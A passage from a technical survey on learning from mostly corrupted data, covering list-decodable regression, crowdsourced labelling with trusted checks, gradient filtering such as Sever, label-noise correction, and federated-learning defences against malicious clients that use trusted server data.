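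The same theorem was useful for the survey with a million questions because an uninformed answer there had a very large loss. A classifier predicts a single label, so an uninformed answer has a loss of log(2) in any dimension.

Using a verified sample to pick a parameter from the ellipse adds further error to the general bound, so the resulting bound gives no guarantee here either.

### What list-decodable regression requires

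Raghavendra and Yau solved regression with a corrupted majority in 2019. Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari (2019) solved it independently at the same time in *List-Decodable Linear Regression*, and also identified a condition on the inputs that mean estimation does not need.

Two linear functions w and w′ give the same prediction for x exactly when ⟨x, w − w′⟩ = 0. If this happens for many inputs, a wrong function can fit many of the good examples perfectly. A distribution is delta-anti-concentrated if, for every nonzero vector v,

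Pr[⟨x, v⟩ = 0] < delta.

For the standard normal distribution, this probability is zero. With noisy labels, the condition must also limit the probability that ⟨x, v⟩ is close to zero.

Without this condition, the data may not identify w*, even when the good labels have no noise. Suppose each x records random answers to d yes-or-no questions as ones and zeros, and the good labels repeat the answer to question i, so w* has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Half of the data is good, and the adversary gives the other half the opposite label, 1 − xᵢ. Every combination of x and y is then equally common, whichever question i is, so the data contains no information about i.

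Any two of the d possible parameters are √2 apart, so a candidate can be within 0.7 of at most one of them. With 10,000 questions, a list of 5,000 candidates misses at least half of the possible parameters. Karmalkar and colleagues extend the example to answers with q possible values, where a 1/q fraction of the data is good.

The answers in this example have bounded covariance, so the clustering method could estimate their mean. Regression fails because changing the function from question i to question j leaves the prediction unchanged for half of the inputs. Karmalkar and colleagues show that the problem becomes solvable if the learner knows that all coordinates of w* have the same magnitude. The difference between two such functions is either small or spread over many coordinates, and a random x rarely makes a sum of many terms exactly zero.

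### An inefficient method that works

Suppose the good labels have no noise and the good inputs are anti-concentrated. A learner with unlimited time could look for sets of alpha·n examples that some linear function fits exactly. If such a set contains more than a fraction delta of the good examples, its function must be w*, since any other linear function agrees with w* on fewer of them.

Listing the functions for all such sets doesn't work, because an adversary can create exponentially many sets that contain few good examples. Karmalkar and colleagues instead choose a probability distribution over the sets that covers the data as evenly as possible. They do this by minimizing Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the probability that a set drawn from this distribution contains example i. The pᵢ always add up to alpha·n.

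This guarantees that the random sets do not neglect the good examples. The good set is itself one of the permitted sets, so the learner could shift a little probability to it. Doing so changes Σpᵢ² at a rate of 2·(Σ_good pᵢ − Σpᵢ²), which cannot be negative at the minimum. Therefore

Σ_good pᵢ ≥ Σpᵢ² ≥ alpha²·n,

where the last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A random set contains, on average, at least a fraction alpha of the good examples.

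If delta is below alpha, a reasonable share of the random sets must contain more than a fraction delta of the good examples. Karmalkar and colleagues show that 20/(alpha − delta) random sets include at least one such set with probability at least 99 per cent. When alpha is 0.1 and delta is very small, the list has about 200 functions, and one of them is exactly w*.

### From sets to a semidefinite program

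To make this efficient, both papers use sum-of-squares programming, the hierarchy of semidefinite programs that also gives lists of means. Let sᵢ be 1 if example i belongs to the chosen set and 0 otherwise. A set and a linear function that fits it are a solution of the polynomial equations

Σᵢ sᵢ = alpha·n, sᵢ² = sᵢ, and sᵢ·(yᵢ − ⟨w, xᵢ⟩) = 0 for every i,

together with ‖w‖² ≤ 1. A distribution over solutions is too large to write down. The program instead looks for a table of numbers that could be the averages of all products of up to k of the variables sᵢ and wⱼ. It requires these averages to be consistent with the equations and to make the average of every squared polynomial nonnegative.

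Such a table is called a pseudo-distribution, because there may be no real distribution with those averages. A computer can find a pseudo-distribution in time n^O(k). The argument about even coverage uses only the averages of the sᵢ, so it still holds.

The learner can't draw random sets from a pseudo-distribution, so Karmalkar and colleagues let every example vote. The vote of example i is

vᵢ = (average of sᵢ·w)/(average of sᵢ),

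which for a real distribution is the average function among the sets that contain example i. The learner draws examples at random, with probability proportional to the average of sᵢ, and puts their votes on the list. Each draw picks a good example with probability at least alpha, and the vote of a good example is accurate at least half the time. At alpha = 0.1, 90 draws are enough for a 99 per cent chance of an accurate candidate.

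As before, the votes of the good examples are accurate because a set with many good examples must use w*, and a set with few has little influence on their votes. Every example has its own parameter, as in the ellipse method, but the argument here relies on anti-concentration instead of the strong convexity used for means.

Raghavendra and Yau use a different rounding step. They assume that an example is good, update the pseudo-distribution accordingly, and repeat with further examples. After a small number of well-chosen examples, nearly all of the remaining solutions use similar functions, and the algorithm outputs one of these functions.

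### What the 2019 algorithms cost

The program can handle only polynomials, so anti-concentration must be expressed with polynomials. Karmalkar and colleagues use a polynomial p with p(0) = 1 for which the average of p(⟨x, v⟩)² is small. For normally distributed inputs, the smallest average a polynomial of degree k can achieve is on the order of 1/√k. To get within eta of w*, their proof needs an average of about alpha²·eta², so k must be about 1/(alpha·eta)⁴.

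The number of examples is exponential in this degree. At alpha = 0.1 and eta = 1/2, it is about d¹⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ if the hidden constant in the exponent is one. The running time is even larger, because its exponent grows like 1/(alpha·eta)⁸. Both algorithms run in polynomial time for any fixed alpha, but neither is practical.

When the labels have noise of standard deviation sigma, Karmalkar and colleagues guarantee an error of order sigma/alpha + eta with O(1/alpha) candidates. Raghavendra and Yau guarantee an error of order sigma/alpha^(3/2) with about (‖w*‖/sigma)^log(1/alpha) candidates, which is about 40,000 if alpha is 0.1 and ‖w*‖ is 100 times sigma.

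Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression*, asked how much of this cost is necessary. For normal inputs and noise, they showed that a learner with unlimited time needs only about d/alpha³ examples to find a list of O(1/alpha) candidates with error

O((sigma/alpha)·√log(1/alpha)).

They also showed that, in high enough dimensions, no list of length polynomial in 1/alpha can have an error much below sigma/alpha. The best possible errors differ only by a logarithmic factor.

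As alpha falls, the error grows much faster than in mean estimation, where it is of order √log(1/alpha) for normal data. If a wrong function is sigma/alpha away from w*, its predictions differ from the correct ones by at most sigma whenever a standard normal variable is between −alpha and alpha, which happens with probability about 0.8·alpha. At alpha = 0.1, a function 10·sigma away from w* is therefore hard to distinguish from w* on about 8 per cent of the good examples.

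### Evidence that regression is hard

The same paper gives evidence that the enormous running times are partly unavoidable for statistical-query algorithms, which access the data only through approximate averages. Suppose w* has length at most 1, sigma is at most alpha, and the list must contain a candidate within 1/4 of w*. Such an algorithm must use exponentially many queries, return an exponentially long list, or estimate an average so precisely that it would need about d^Ω(1/√alpha) examples.

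The lower bound comes from hiding w* in one direction, as in mean estimation. Among good examples with a given label, the inputs are standard normal in every direction orthogonal to w*, but along w* they are narrowly distributed around a centre that depends on the label. For each label, the adversary adds inputs so that many moments along w* match those of a standard normal distribution. Very large labels require a greater share of bad data, but they are rare among the good examples, so the adversary can still keep the overall fraction of bad data to 1 − alpha.

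The exponent in this lower bound is much smaller than those of the known algorithms. At alpha = 0.01, 1/√alpha is 10, while the number of examples used by the 2019 algorithms has an exponent of order 1/alpha⁴, or 100 million. The lower bound therefore allows for a much faster algorithm, but no algorithm in this class can keep its exponent fixed as alpha shrinks.

Adversarial data makes a larger difference here than for clusters with bounded covariance or graph communities. Diakonikolas and colleagues compare their result with an earlier algorithm for clean mixtures of k well-separated linear functions, whose complexity grows only slightly faster than a polynomial in k. Treating one component as good data and the others as corruption would lose this advantage.

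### Several examples from each source

Much real data comes in batches, such as a user's film ratings or the readings of one sensor. Das, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient List-Decodable Regression using Batches*, assume that a fraction alpha of the sources are good and that each source supplies n examples. All the examples from a good source come from the target distribution, while the other sources may supply anything. (Here n is the number of examples per source instead of the total number.)

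Averaging the gradients within a batch divides their variance by n, which removes the obstacle from the first calculation. The algorithm uses a multifilter to split the batches into overlapping groups whose gradients do not vary too much. It then looks for a parameter at which a group's average gradient is nearly zero. If an adequate share of the group is good, the average gradient of the good batches must also be small there. For half the squared loss with standard normal inputs, that average is u = w − w*, which gives

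‖u‖ ≤ c·√((2‖u‖² + sigma²)/(alpha·n))

for some constant c.

The distance from w*, ‖u‖, appears on both sides of the inequality. With n = 1, the right-hand side can be larger than ‖u‖ at any distance, so the inequality does not bound ‖u‖. Larger batches shrink the coefficient of ‖u‖ on the right, and when alpha·n is at least 4c², the inequality implies that ‖u‖ is at most √2·c·sigma/√(alpha·n).

Das and colleagues prove this with an additional logarithmic factor. Their algorithm needs n to be at least of order log²(2/alpha)/alpha and returns at most 4/alpha² candidates, one of which has an error of order log(2/alpha)·sigma/√(alpha·n). It runs in time polynomial in d and 1/alpha. The inputs must have well-behaved fourth moments, bounded length and enough variance in every direction, but they need not be normal.

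At alpha = 0.01, with constants set to one, each source must supply about 2,800 examples, and the error is about sigma. With only one example per source, the lower bound on any method's error is about 47·sigma. The comparison favours batches because they contain far more data, but it also shows how useful it is to know which examples come from the same source.

Batches can also replace verified samples when choosing from the list. To find a model for one source's data, the learner can hold out a few of that source's examples and see which candidate predicts them best. This is useful when the population contains several kinds of user, since each user can get the right candidate for their kind.

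### Smaller batches

Few users rate thousands of films, so a method that works with smaller batches is useful. Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments*, reduce the required batch size by turning regression into a series of mean-estimation problems. When the inputs have the identity as their second-moment matrix, the average of y·x is w*. Each batch therefore gives a noisy estimate of w*, and a list-decoding algorithm for means finds a few candidates for w*.

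For each candidate β, the algorithm replaces every label y with y − ⟨β, x⟩. The solution to the new regression problem is w* − β. If β is within ‖w*‖/2 of w*, this solution is at most half as long as w*, so the estimates vary less and the next round is more accurate.

A method that uses only variances has an error of about ‖w*‖/√(alpha·n) in the first round, so n must still be larger than 1/alpha. The 2025 algorithm instead uses sum-of-squares programs and higher moments. For a chosen whole number k, it needs batches of about k²·alpha^(−6/k) examples and has an error of order k·sigma·alpha^(−3/k)/√n. It also requires bounds on the inputs' higher moments that have simple algebraic proofs, as they do for normally distributed data.

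Without pruning, the number of candidates would multiply in every round. The algorithm therefore keeps a candidate only if, on enough of the batches, it predicts better than every candidate far from it. The best candidate passes this test because the candidates far from it are also far from w*. The final list has O(1/alpha) entries.

The table below lists what each of these methods requires, ignoring constants, when the inputs have the standard normal distribution. The number of sources includes the bad ones, and the row for Das and colleagues is for the smallest permitted batches.

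| Method | Examples per source | Sources | List length | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited time (Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2021) | 1 | d/alpha³ | 1/alpha | (sigma/alpha)·√log(1/alpha) |
| Karmalkar and colleagues | 1 | (d/(alpha·eta))^(1/(alpha·eta)⁴) | 1/alpha | sigma/alpha + eta |
| Raghavendra and Yau | 1 | d^(1/alpha⁴) | (‖w*‖/sigma)^log(1/alpha) | sigma/alpha^(3/2) |
| Das and colleagues | log²(2/alpha)/alpha | d·log(d)/alpha³ | 1/alpha² | sigma |
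| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2025 | k²·alpha^(−6/k) | (kd)^k/alpha + 1/alpha³ | 1/alpha | k·sigma·alpha^(−3/k)/√n |

The reduction in batch size is modest unless alpha is very small. At alpha = 0.01 and with constants set to one, the best choice is k = 14, which reduces the batch size from about 2,800 to 1,400. In 10,000 dimensions, the formula then requires roughly 10^74 sources. At alpha = 0.001, the batch size can fall from about 58,000 to 3,200, but k must be 21.

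Batches of about log²(1/alpha) examples appear to be near the limit for this approach, and even at that size the running time is more than polynomial. Diakonikolas and colleagues give evidence that much smaller batches are no easier than single examples. If a tenth of single examples are good, grouping them at random into threes makes each batch entirely good with probability 1/1,000. An efficient method for batches of three at alpha = 0.001 would therefore also work for single examples at alpha = 0.1. The general hardness result limits what such a method could achieve.

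### When labels contain no information

With a corrupted majority, binary labels are much less informative than real-valued ones. Suppose the inputs are standard normal and the good labels are sign(⟨w*, x⟩). Half of the data is good, and the adversary supplies the other half with inputs from the same distribution and the opposite labels. Each label is then equally likely to be +1 or −1, independently of x, so the data has the same distribution for every w* and contains no information about it. If less than half of the data is good, the adversary can achieve the same result by giving opposite labels to as many points as there are good ones and labelling the rest at random.

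A short list of candidates doesn't solve this problem. A half-space at angle theta from the correct one mislabels a fraction theta/π of the inputs, and in high dimensions most directions are nearly orthogonal to any given candidate. In 10,000 dimensions, the probability that a fixed candidate has an error below 40 per cent for a random w* is at most about 10^−207, so even a list of 10^200 candidates almost certainly contains none that accurate.

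Verified samples don't make the untrusted data useful either. The learner could have generated the same untrusted data itself by tossing coins, so the verified samples must be enough on their own, and their number must grow in proportion to d.

This explains why the general bound for logistic loss is vacuous, and shows that no better algorithm or proof could fix it. The problem resembles the questionnaire because two orthogonal half-spaces agree on half of all inputs. In regression with normal inputs, by contrast, a wrong function almost never predicts a real-valued label exactly.

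### What assumptions about the inputs recover

When most labels are correct, the data contains information, but using it can be computationally hard. Charikar and colleagues cite NP-hardness results for half-spaces, but these results allow arbitrary inputs, so assumptions about the input distribution can get around them.

Charikar and colleagues mention strong results by Klivans and colleagues (2009) and Awasthi and colleagues (2014) for data in which a minority is corrupted and the inputs follow an isotropic log-concave distribution. Such a distribution, like the standard normal, has equal variance in every direction and a density whose logarithm is concave.

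*Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* states a similar guarantee for standard normal inputs when only the labels are corrupt. It uses an agnostic learner, which finds a rule that agrees with the given labels almost as often as the best half-space does. If a fraction alpha of the workers always answer correctly and each input goes to one random worker, the error is at most

(1 − alpha) + epsilon,

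with about d^poly(1/epsilon) labelled inputs. At alpha = 0.9 the error is little more than 10 per cent. At alpha = 0.1 the bound is 90 per cent, whereas tossing a coin gives 50. No single answer can guarantee less than 50 per cent when alpha is at most 1/2, since the true rule and its opposite can produce identical data.

### Testing the crowd with trusted labels

Zeng and Shen avoid this limit by asking several workers about the same input and checking a few answers with a trusted source. A fraction alpha of the workers are reliable, and each of these mislabels any given input with probability at most eta (here an error rate, not the accuracy from regression). The other workers may coordinate their answers.

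On any input, a share of about (1 − eta)·alpha of the crowd answers correctly, so any majority larger than 1 − (1 − eta)·alpha must be right. If the majority is smaller, both answers have substantial support. The learner then asks the trusted source for the correct label and stops using workers who got it wrong. In practice, it tests each new worker on the checked inputs before using any of their other answers.

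Suppose a fifth of the workers are reliable and eta is 1 per cent. A majority above 80.2 per cent must then be right. If the majority is smaller, at least 19.8 per cent of the crowd is wrong, and using one trusted label to remove them loses only about 1 per cent of the reliable workers. Even if the adversary loses as few workers as possible each time, four trusted labels raise the reliable share from 20 per cent to 25, 32, 47 and then 87 per cent.

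The bad workers can avoid removal only by almost unanimously giving the right answer, which helps the learner as much as removing them would. Once majority votes are reliable, an ordinary learning algorithm can use them as labels.

Zeng and Shen prove that this works for any class of rules that an efficient algorithm can learn from clean labels, and for any distribution of inputs. The error can be made arbitrarily small. The number of trusted labels needed depends on alpha but not on the dimension or the target error, and the number of crowd labels needed is a constant multiple of the number needed if every label were clean.

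A second version reduces the number of labels by asking workers to compare inputs, for example which of two patients is more likely to need intensive care. The comparisons put the inputs in order, and a few labels then show where the boundary lies. The number of crowd labels falls from roughly d/epsilon to log(d/epsilon), where d now measures the complexity of the class of rules. With d = 1,000 and epsilon = 0.01, it falls from 100,000 to about 12, ignoring constants and smaller factors. The number of comparisons still grows with d/epsilon.

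The guarantee holds only if eta is below alpha/16, so the reliable workers must make very few errors. If a tenth of the crowd is reliable, each reliable worker may be wrong at most 0.6 per cent of the time. The guarantee also assumes that the learner chooses the inputs itself, and it no longer applies if an adversary can supply false inputs as well as false labels.

### Classification from batches

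When sources supply their own inputs, the learner can't compare their answers to the same question. Das and colleagues cite earlier work on classification from untrusted batches, but that work assumes most sources are genuine.

The general theorem does give a guarantee for a corrupted majority if the learner treats each source's average logistic loss as one convex function. With n labels per source, S is at most about 1/√n for standard normal inputs, so the excess loss of the best parameter in the ellipse is at most

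18·r/√(alpha·n).

At r = 5, the best parameter has a logistic loss of about 0.13, compared with 0.69 for the zero parameter. The bound is lower than the loss at zero once each source supplies about 25,000/alpha labels, or 80/alpha if the constant is one instead of 18. We can then use a trusted source of similar size to select a parameter from the ellipse, because the average loss on its data differs from the population loss by order r/√(alpha·n) throughout the ellipse.

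The same approach gives a nonvacuous bound for regression, also with batches of order 1/alpha, but with an even larger constant. It does not produce a short list for either regression or classification. When n is smaller than d, each source's loss is flat in at least d − n directions, so the clustering method does not apply. Das and colleagues' algorithm does produce a short list in this setting for regression, but none of the results described here does so for classification.

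## Gradient-based training with a trusted reference

For a network with a million weights and 50,000 training examples, the ellipse method has 50 billion unknowns in its separate parameters, plus a matrix Y with a trillion entries. Researchers who train real models have therefore looked for less computationally demanding defences, which keep ordinary gradient descent and only change which gradients it uses. These defences need most of the data to be good, unless the learner has a trusted reference.

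### Removing the gradients that stand out

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, designed a defence of this kind for a corrupted minority. It works with any standard learning procedure:

1. Fit the model to all the remaining data.
2. Compute the gradient of each point's loss at the fitted parameter, and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most, which is the top singular direction of the matrix they form. Score each point by its squared projection onto that direction.
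4. If the scores are small in total, stop. Otherwise remove the points with the highest scores and start again.

In the version with a proof, the fourth step draws a random threshold between zero and the highest score and removes every point at or above it. A point's chance of removal is then proportional to its score, similar to how the ellipse method lowers each weight in proportion to the extra loss.

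A few bad points can move the fit far only if their gradients are large and point in a common direction. Such gradients produce a large singular value, which takes little computation to find.

Suppose that a fraction epsilon of the data is bad and that, at every parameter, the good gradients have variance at most sigma² in every direction and an average close to the population gradient. With probability at least 9/10, Sever stops at a parameter where no small permitted move lowers the population loss at a rate above O(sigma·√epsilon) plus the learning procedure's tolerance. This holds even for non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks. For convex losses, it implies an excess loss of O(sigma·r·√epsilon), which goes to zero as epsilon does, unlike the ellipse method's bound.

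Diakonikolas and colleagues tested a simpler version, which removes a fixed share of the points in each of a few rounds. They used ridge regression to predict the activity of drug compounds, with 3,084 training examples in 410 dimensions. They also used a support vector machine to classify Enron emails as spam or not, with 4,137 training examples in 5,116 dimensions. The baselines included no defence, random subsampling, and removing points with unusual inputs, large losses or large gradients.

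| Task | Bad data added | Error on clean data | Sever | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug activity (mean squared error) | 10% | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.51 to 2.33 |
| Spam (share misclassified) | 1% | 3% | 7.3% | 13.4% to 20.5% |

Most baselines did worse on the regression task than no defence at all, because they removed mainly good points.

With 3 per cent bad emails, Sever's worst error rose to 13.5 per cent. Six of the 48 attacks were responsible. Some of their planted emails were classified correctly at first, so they had zero gradient and no score. The filter could detect them only after it had removed others. A third round of filtering reduced the error for all six attacks to 7.4 per cent or less. The experiments somewhat favoured the defences, which used the true corruption rate to set how many points to remove.

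### Why the filter fails against a majority

Suppose a fraction alpha of the points is good, with gradients close to some vector g, and the bad points all have gradient b. Training stops where the average gradient is zero, so

alpha·g + (1 − alpha)·b = 0, or b = −(alpha/(1 − alpha))·g.

At alpha = 0.9, the bad gradients are nine times as long as the good ones and have 81 times the score, so the filter finds them easily. At alpha = 0.1, the good gradients are nine times as long as the bad ones, and they determine the direction of greatest variation. If the good gradients are nearly identical, the random threshold removes almost all the good points in the first round and, with probability 80/81, none of the bad ones.

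A smaller threshold or a different score would not help, because the minority's average gradient must always be larger to balance the majority's. Diakonikolas and colleagues mention a milder form of the problem that can occur even when most data is good. Their guarantee assumes that the good gradients have no large singular values, but real data sets often have a few even without corruption.

### One choice per step

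A list-decoding algorithm for means would keep both groups. Applied to the gradients at the current parameter, it returns m candidates, one of which is close to the true gradient. But each candidate leads to a different next parameter, where the algorithm returns another m candidates, so after T steps there are m^T possible paths. With ten candidates and 50 steps, there are 10^50 paths, and only a few follow a good candidate at every step.

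With a verified set, the learner needs to follow only one path. At each step, it tries all m candidates, measures each resulting model's loss on the verified samples, and continues from the model with the lowest loss. With m = 10, fifty steps take 500 evaluations.

The number of verified samples also stays manageable, even if the learner reuses the same ones at every step. Their average loss only has to be accurate at the m^T models the learner could reach, and the number of samples needed grows with the logarithm of that count, which is T·log(m). In the earlier example, one choice among ten candidates took 300 samples. At the same accuracy, 50 successive choices take about 5,900, however many parameters the model has. This calculation assumes that the untrusted gradients depend on the verified samples only through the choices already made.

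For convex losses, gradient-based training is nearly as accurate as the ellipse method. With bounded covariance, the best candidate gradient has an error of about S/√alpha, up to a logarithmic factor. If the learner reaches a parameter where the norm of the population gradient is at most this error, the excess loss is at most 2r times the error, which is of the same order as the general theorem's bound.

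List-decoding a million-dimensional gradient at every step would still take a lot of computation. Practical methods instead compare the untrusted data directly with the trusted set.

### Learning how the labels went wrong

When only the labels are corrupted, we can use a trusted set to estimate how they differ from the true ones. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks on Labels Corrupted by Severe Noise*, train a network to predict the untrusted labels. They then run it on the trusted examples of each class i and average its predicted probabilities. These averages form row i of a matrix C, whose entry Cᵢⱼ estimates how often an example of class i receives label j.

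A second network predicts the true class. For untrusted examples, its output passes through C before being compared with the label, so the network is not penalized for disagreeing with a label when C accounts for the disagreement. For trusted examples, the output is compared with the label directly. With ten classes, C has only 90 free entries, so estimating it from the trusted set means fitting far fewer parameters than training a network on that set would.

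In one test, the untrusted labels came from a poorly trained network. They were wrong for 60 per cent of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and for 93 per cent in CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The table gives the percentage of test images misclassified:

| Data set | Trusted images | Trusted images only | All data, no correction | Loss correction |
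|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 62.9 | 28.3 | 26.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 39.6 | 27.1 | 21.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 31.3 | 25.9 | 19.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,500 | 82.4 | 71.1 | 68.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 67.3 | 66.0 | 56.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 12,500 | 52.2 | 56.9 | 40.8 |

The untrusted data helps even when 93 per cent of its labels are wrong, but most of the gain with 500 trusted images comes without any correction. The wrong labels are spread over many classes, so the right label can still be the most common one for a given kind of image. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, so labels that are right 7 per cent of the time are seven times as accurate as random guesses.

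The usefulness of the untrusted data depends on how much information its labels retain, not on how many are wrong. If every cat is labelled as a dog, every dog as a horse, and so on, all the labels are wrong, but the true labels can be recovered completely using C. If the labels are uniformly random, all the rows of C are equal and the untrusted data is useless, as with the coin-toss labels for half-spaces.

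The method assumes that, given the image, the untrusted label is independent of the true class. Hendrycks and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the image determines its class. However, C averages over all the images in a class, so an adversary who mislabels some kinds of cat and not others can produce the same C as random mislabelling. The correction is then wrong both for the kinds that were mislabelled and for those that were not. The experiments test severe noise but not the adversarial corruption allowed in the general problem.

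### Clients that send false updates

In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends out the current model, each client trains it further on its own data, and the server averages the changes the clients send back. If each client's average loss is one function fᵢ, this is the general problem, with clients in place of data points. A malicious client can send any update, so a plain average is unsafe.

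Many defences replace the average with a median, or with updates that lie close to many others, and so need an honest majority. This is still the usual assumption, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence against hidden triggers in the trained model, calls it standard. *SENTINEL* (2026) covers training where different groups of workers hold different layers, and its convergence result needs an honest majority in every group. Because workers are assigned to groups at random, the overall malicious share has to be well below half. For ten groups of 100 workers, its formula allows a malicious share of 31 per cent if every group is to have an honest majority with 99 per cent probability.

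A server with some trusted data can try to train without relying on an honest majority of workers. *Zeno* (2018) scores each proposed gradient by its effect on the loss over a sample held by the server, and averages the highest-ranked gradients. The paper claims that this method tolerates any number of faulty workers and converges as fast as training without faults.

In *Trial and Trust*, Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025) report an error in the proof for Zeno. Zeno draws a new sample in each round, and the proof treats that sample's loss at the next model as an unbiased estimate of the population loss. But the server uses the same sample to choose that model, so the estimate is biased downward.

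Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, use the trusted data to judge directions. In each round, the server computes its own update g₀ from a small clean "root" data set. The score of client i's update gᵢ is the cosine of its angle with g₀, or zero if the cosine is negative. The server then rescales every update to the length of g₀ and takes the weighted average

(Σᵢ sᵢ·(‖g₀‖/‖gᵢ‖)·gᵢ)/Σᵢ sᵢ,

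where sᵢ is the score. Rescaling prevents malicious clients from gaining influence by sending very long updates.

Cao and colleagues report a test error of 4 per cent on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with fewer than 100 root examples and 60 per cent of clients malicious. Plain averaging had the same error when there was no attack. The malicious clients colluded and tailored their updates to the defence, so this result is stronger evidence than a test with fixed attacks.

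The angle test still leaves an adversary much freedom. Every update included in the average has a positive component along g₀, so the average does too, whatever the share of malicious clients. But g₀ is only one direction in a space with as many dimensions as the model has weights, so malicious clients can combine a small component along g₀ with a large harmful one in other directions. Cao and colleagues also found that the method works only when the root data does not differ too much from the clients' data.

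### Tests with half or more of the clients malicious

Three more recent papers test image classifiers with small convolutional networks when at least half of the clients are malicious.

Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, evaluate each client's model on the server's trusted data. They divide the losses into a low and a high cluster and average the models in the low one. Five of the ten clients in their tests are malicious, the smallest number that removes the honest majority, and they act independently of each other. Multi-Krum, an older defence that averages the updates closest to their neighbours, did about as well in most of the tests when told how many clients were malicious. But when the attackers falsified labels, its accuracy fell below 50 per cent on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar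 dataset of clothing images.

*FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) considers a much higher share of malicious clients, 90 per cent of 30. The server sends every client a few trusted images, and each client trains on many copies of them along with its own data. An honestly trained model should then be very confident about these images. The server compares each model's confidence with that of a reference model, then uses a classifier trained on simulated honest and malicious clients to choose which clients to exclude.

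The theory relies on the verified data being secret, but in this design every malicious client has a copy. A client could fit the trusted images properly and still corrupt the model's behaviour on other images. The server also has to simulate the attacks in advance.

The attacks seem to have been weak. Taking the median of each weight still gave 76 per cent accuracy on MNIST, although 90 per cent of clients could set every median to any value if they coordinated. Jiang and colleagues also report 93 per cent accuracy on MNIST when the data is split very unevenly. With the split they describe, three honest clients picked at random would have images of only about three of the ten digits on average, so honest data alone can hardly explain that accuracy.

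Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, make 60 per cent of several hundred clients malicious and give the server 900 images that do not match the clients' data. For EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, the server's images show characters in a computer font. For CIFAR-10, they come from another photo collection that has no frogs, one of CIFAR-10's ten classes.

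In each round, the server samples 20 clients and estimates how much each client's update would reduce the loss on its own images, with a penalty for large updates. It discards the worse half of the updates and takes the geometric median of the rest, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. It limits the length of the result, then trains briefly on its own images.

On average, 12 of the 20 sampled clients are malicious. A perfect filter would discard 10 of them, leaving 8 honest clients and 2 malicious ones, so the median would again have an honest majority. But in about one in eight rounds, the sample contains five or fewer honest clients, and even a perfect filter cannot restore the majority. If more than three quarters of all clients were malicious, this would happen in most rounds.

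Neither filtering nor server training is enough alone. On the more uneven of two EMNIST splits, this filter without server training gave 2 per cent accuracy, no better than guessing among 45 classes. Server training without a filter gave at most 9 per cent, while the two together gave 77 per cent.

The table compares the three papers. It leaves out the uneven split in *FedGuard*, and for Mai and colleagues it gives the best setting for each of two splits. The trusted-set sizes for the first two papers follow from the proportions they state.

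| Paper | Data set | Malicious clients | Trusted images | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kritharakis and colleagues | MNIST | 50% | 4,000 | 98% | 98% |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 50% | 4,000 | 89% | 89% |
| | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 5,000 | 65% | 67% |
| Jiang and colleagues | MNIST | 90% | 7 | 96% | 99% |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 90% | 7 | 88% | 90% |
| | Traffic signs | 90% | 5 | 98% | 100% |
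| Mai and colleagues | EMNIST | 60% | 900 | 77% and 80% | 85% and 86% |
| | CIFAR-10 | 60% | 900 | 45% and 54% | 71% and 74% |

### Would the trusted data have been enough?

A defence is only worth using if it beats a model trained on the trusted data alone. Of these three papers, only Mai and colleagues' paper reports that comparison. Training on its 900 trusted images alone gave about 22 per cent accuracy on both data sets, so the clients' updates helped a great deal even though most were malicious. Part of the difference arises because the server's images match the test images poorly.

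The trusted datasets in *FedGuard* are too small to include every class. The seven digit images leave out at least three of the ten digits, and the five traffic-sign images leave out at least 38 of the 43 kinds of sign. FLTrust did badly in the same tests, scoring 26 per cent on MNIST, but it had to compute its reference update from the same seven images instead of nearly 100.

The missing comparison matters most for Kritharakis and colleagues, whose server has 5,000 trusted CIFAR-10 images, as many as each client. Their model was right 65 per cent of the time. In the experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues, a network trained on 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images alone was right 69 per cent of the time, but that network was much larger, so these results don't show whether the clients helped. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), which studies hidden triggers in federated learning, suggests limiting the server's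 clean data to between 1 and 4 per cent of the total, because a server with more could train its own model. The 5,000 images are 10 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set.

### What the proofs cover

Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Mai and colleagues offer proofs. Kritharakis and colleagues sketch one for the case where the server keeps only the model with the lowest trusted loss. That model's trusted loss is no higher than any honest client's. So if the trusted loss is within delta of the population loss at every parameter, the model's population loss is at most 2·delta above the honest clients' average. This argument needs only one honest client. Kritharakis and colleagues say delta shrinks like one over the number of trusted examples, but the usual rate is one over its square root.

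Molodtsov and colleagues prove a full convergence theorem that also needs only one honest client per round. Their server weights each gradient by how much a step along it would lower the loss on N trusted examples, smooths the weights over time, and ignores gradients that would raise that loss. They tested their methods on CIFAR-10, on heart recordings from medical institutions and on a ranking task. The theorem assumes a smooth, convex trusted loss, gradient noise with variance at most sigma², and honest clients with similar data. After T rounds, the average squared length of the population gradient is at most

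4D/(alpha·b·h·T) + 6·L·h·sigma² + 3·delta₁ + 4·zeta(N).

Here D is how far the trusted loss starts above its minimum, h is the step size, b is the weight given to the newest scores, and L bounds how fast the gradient changes. The last two terms measure how much the honest clients' gradients differ from the population gradient and the error zeta(N) from having only N trusted examples. This sampling error shrinks roughly like 1/N.

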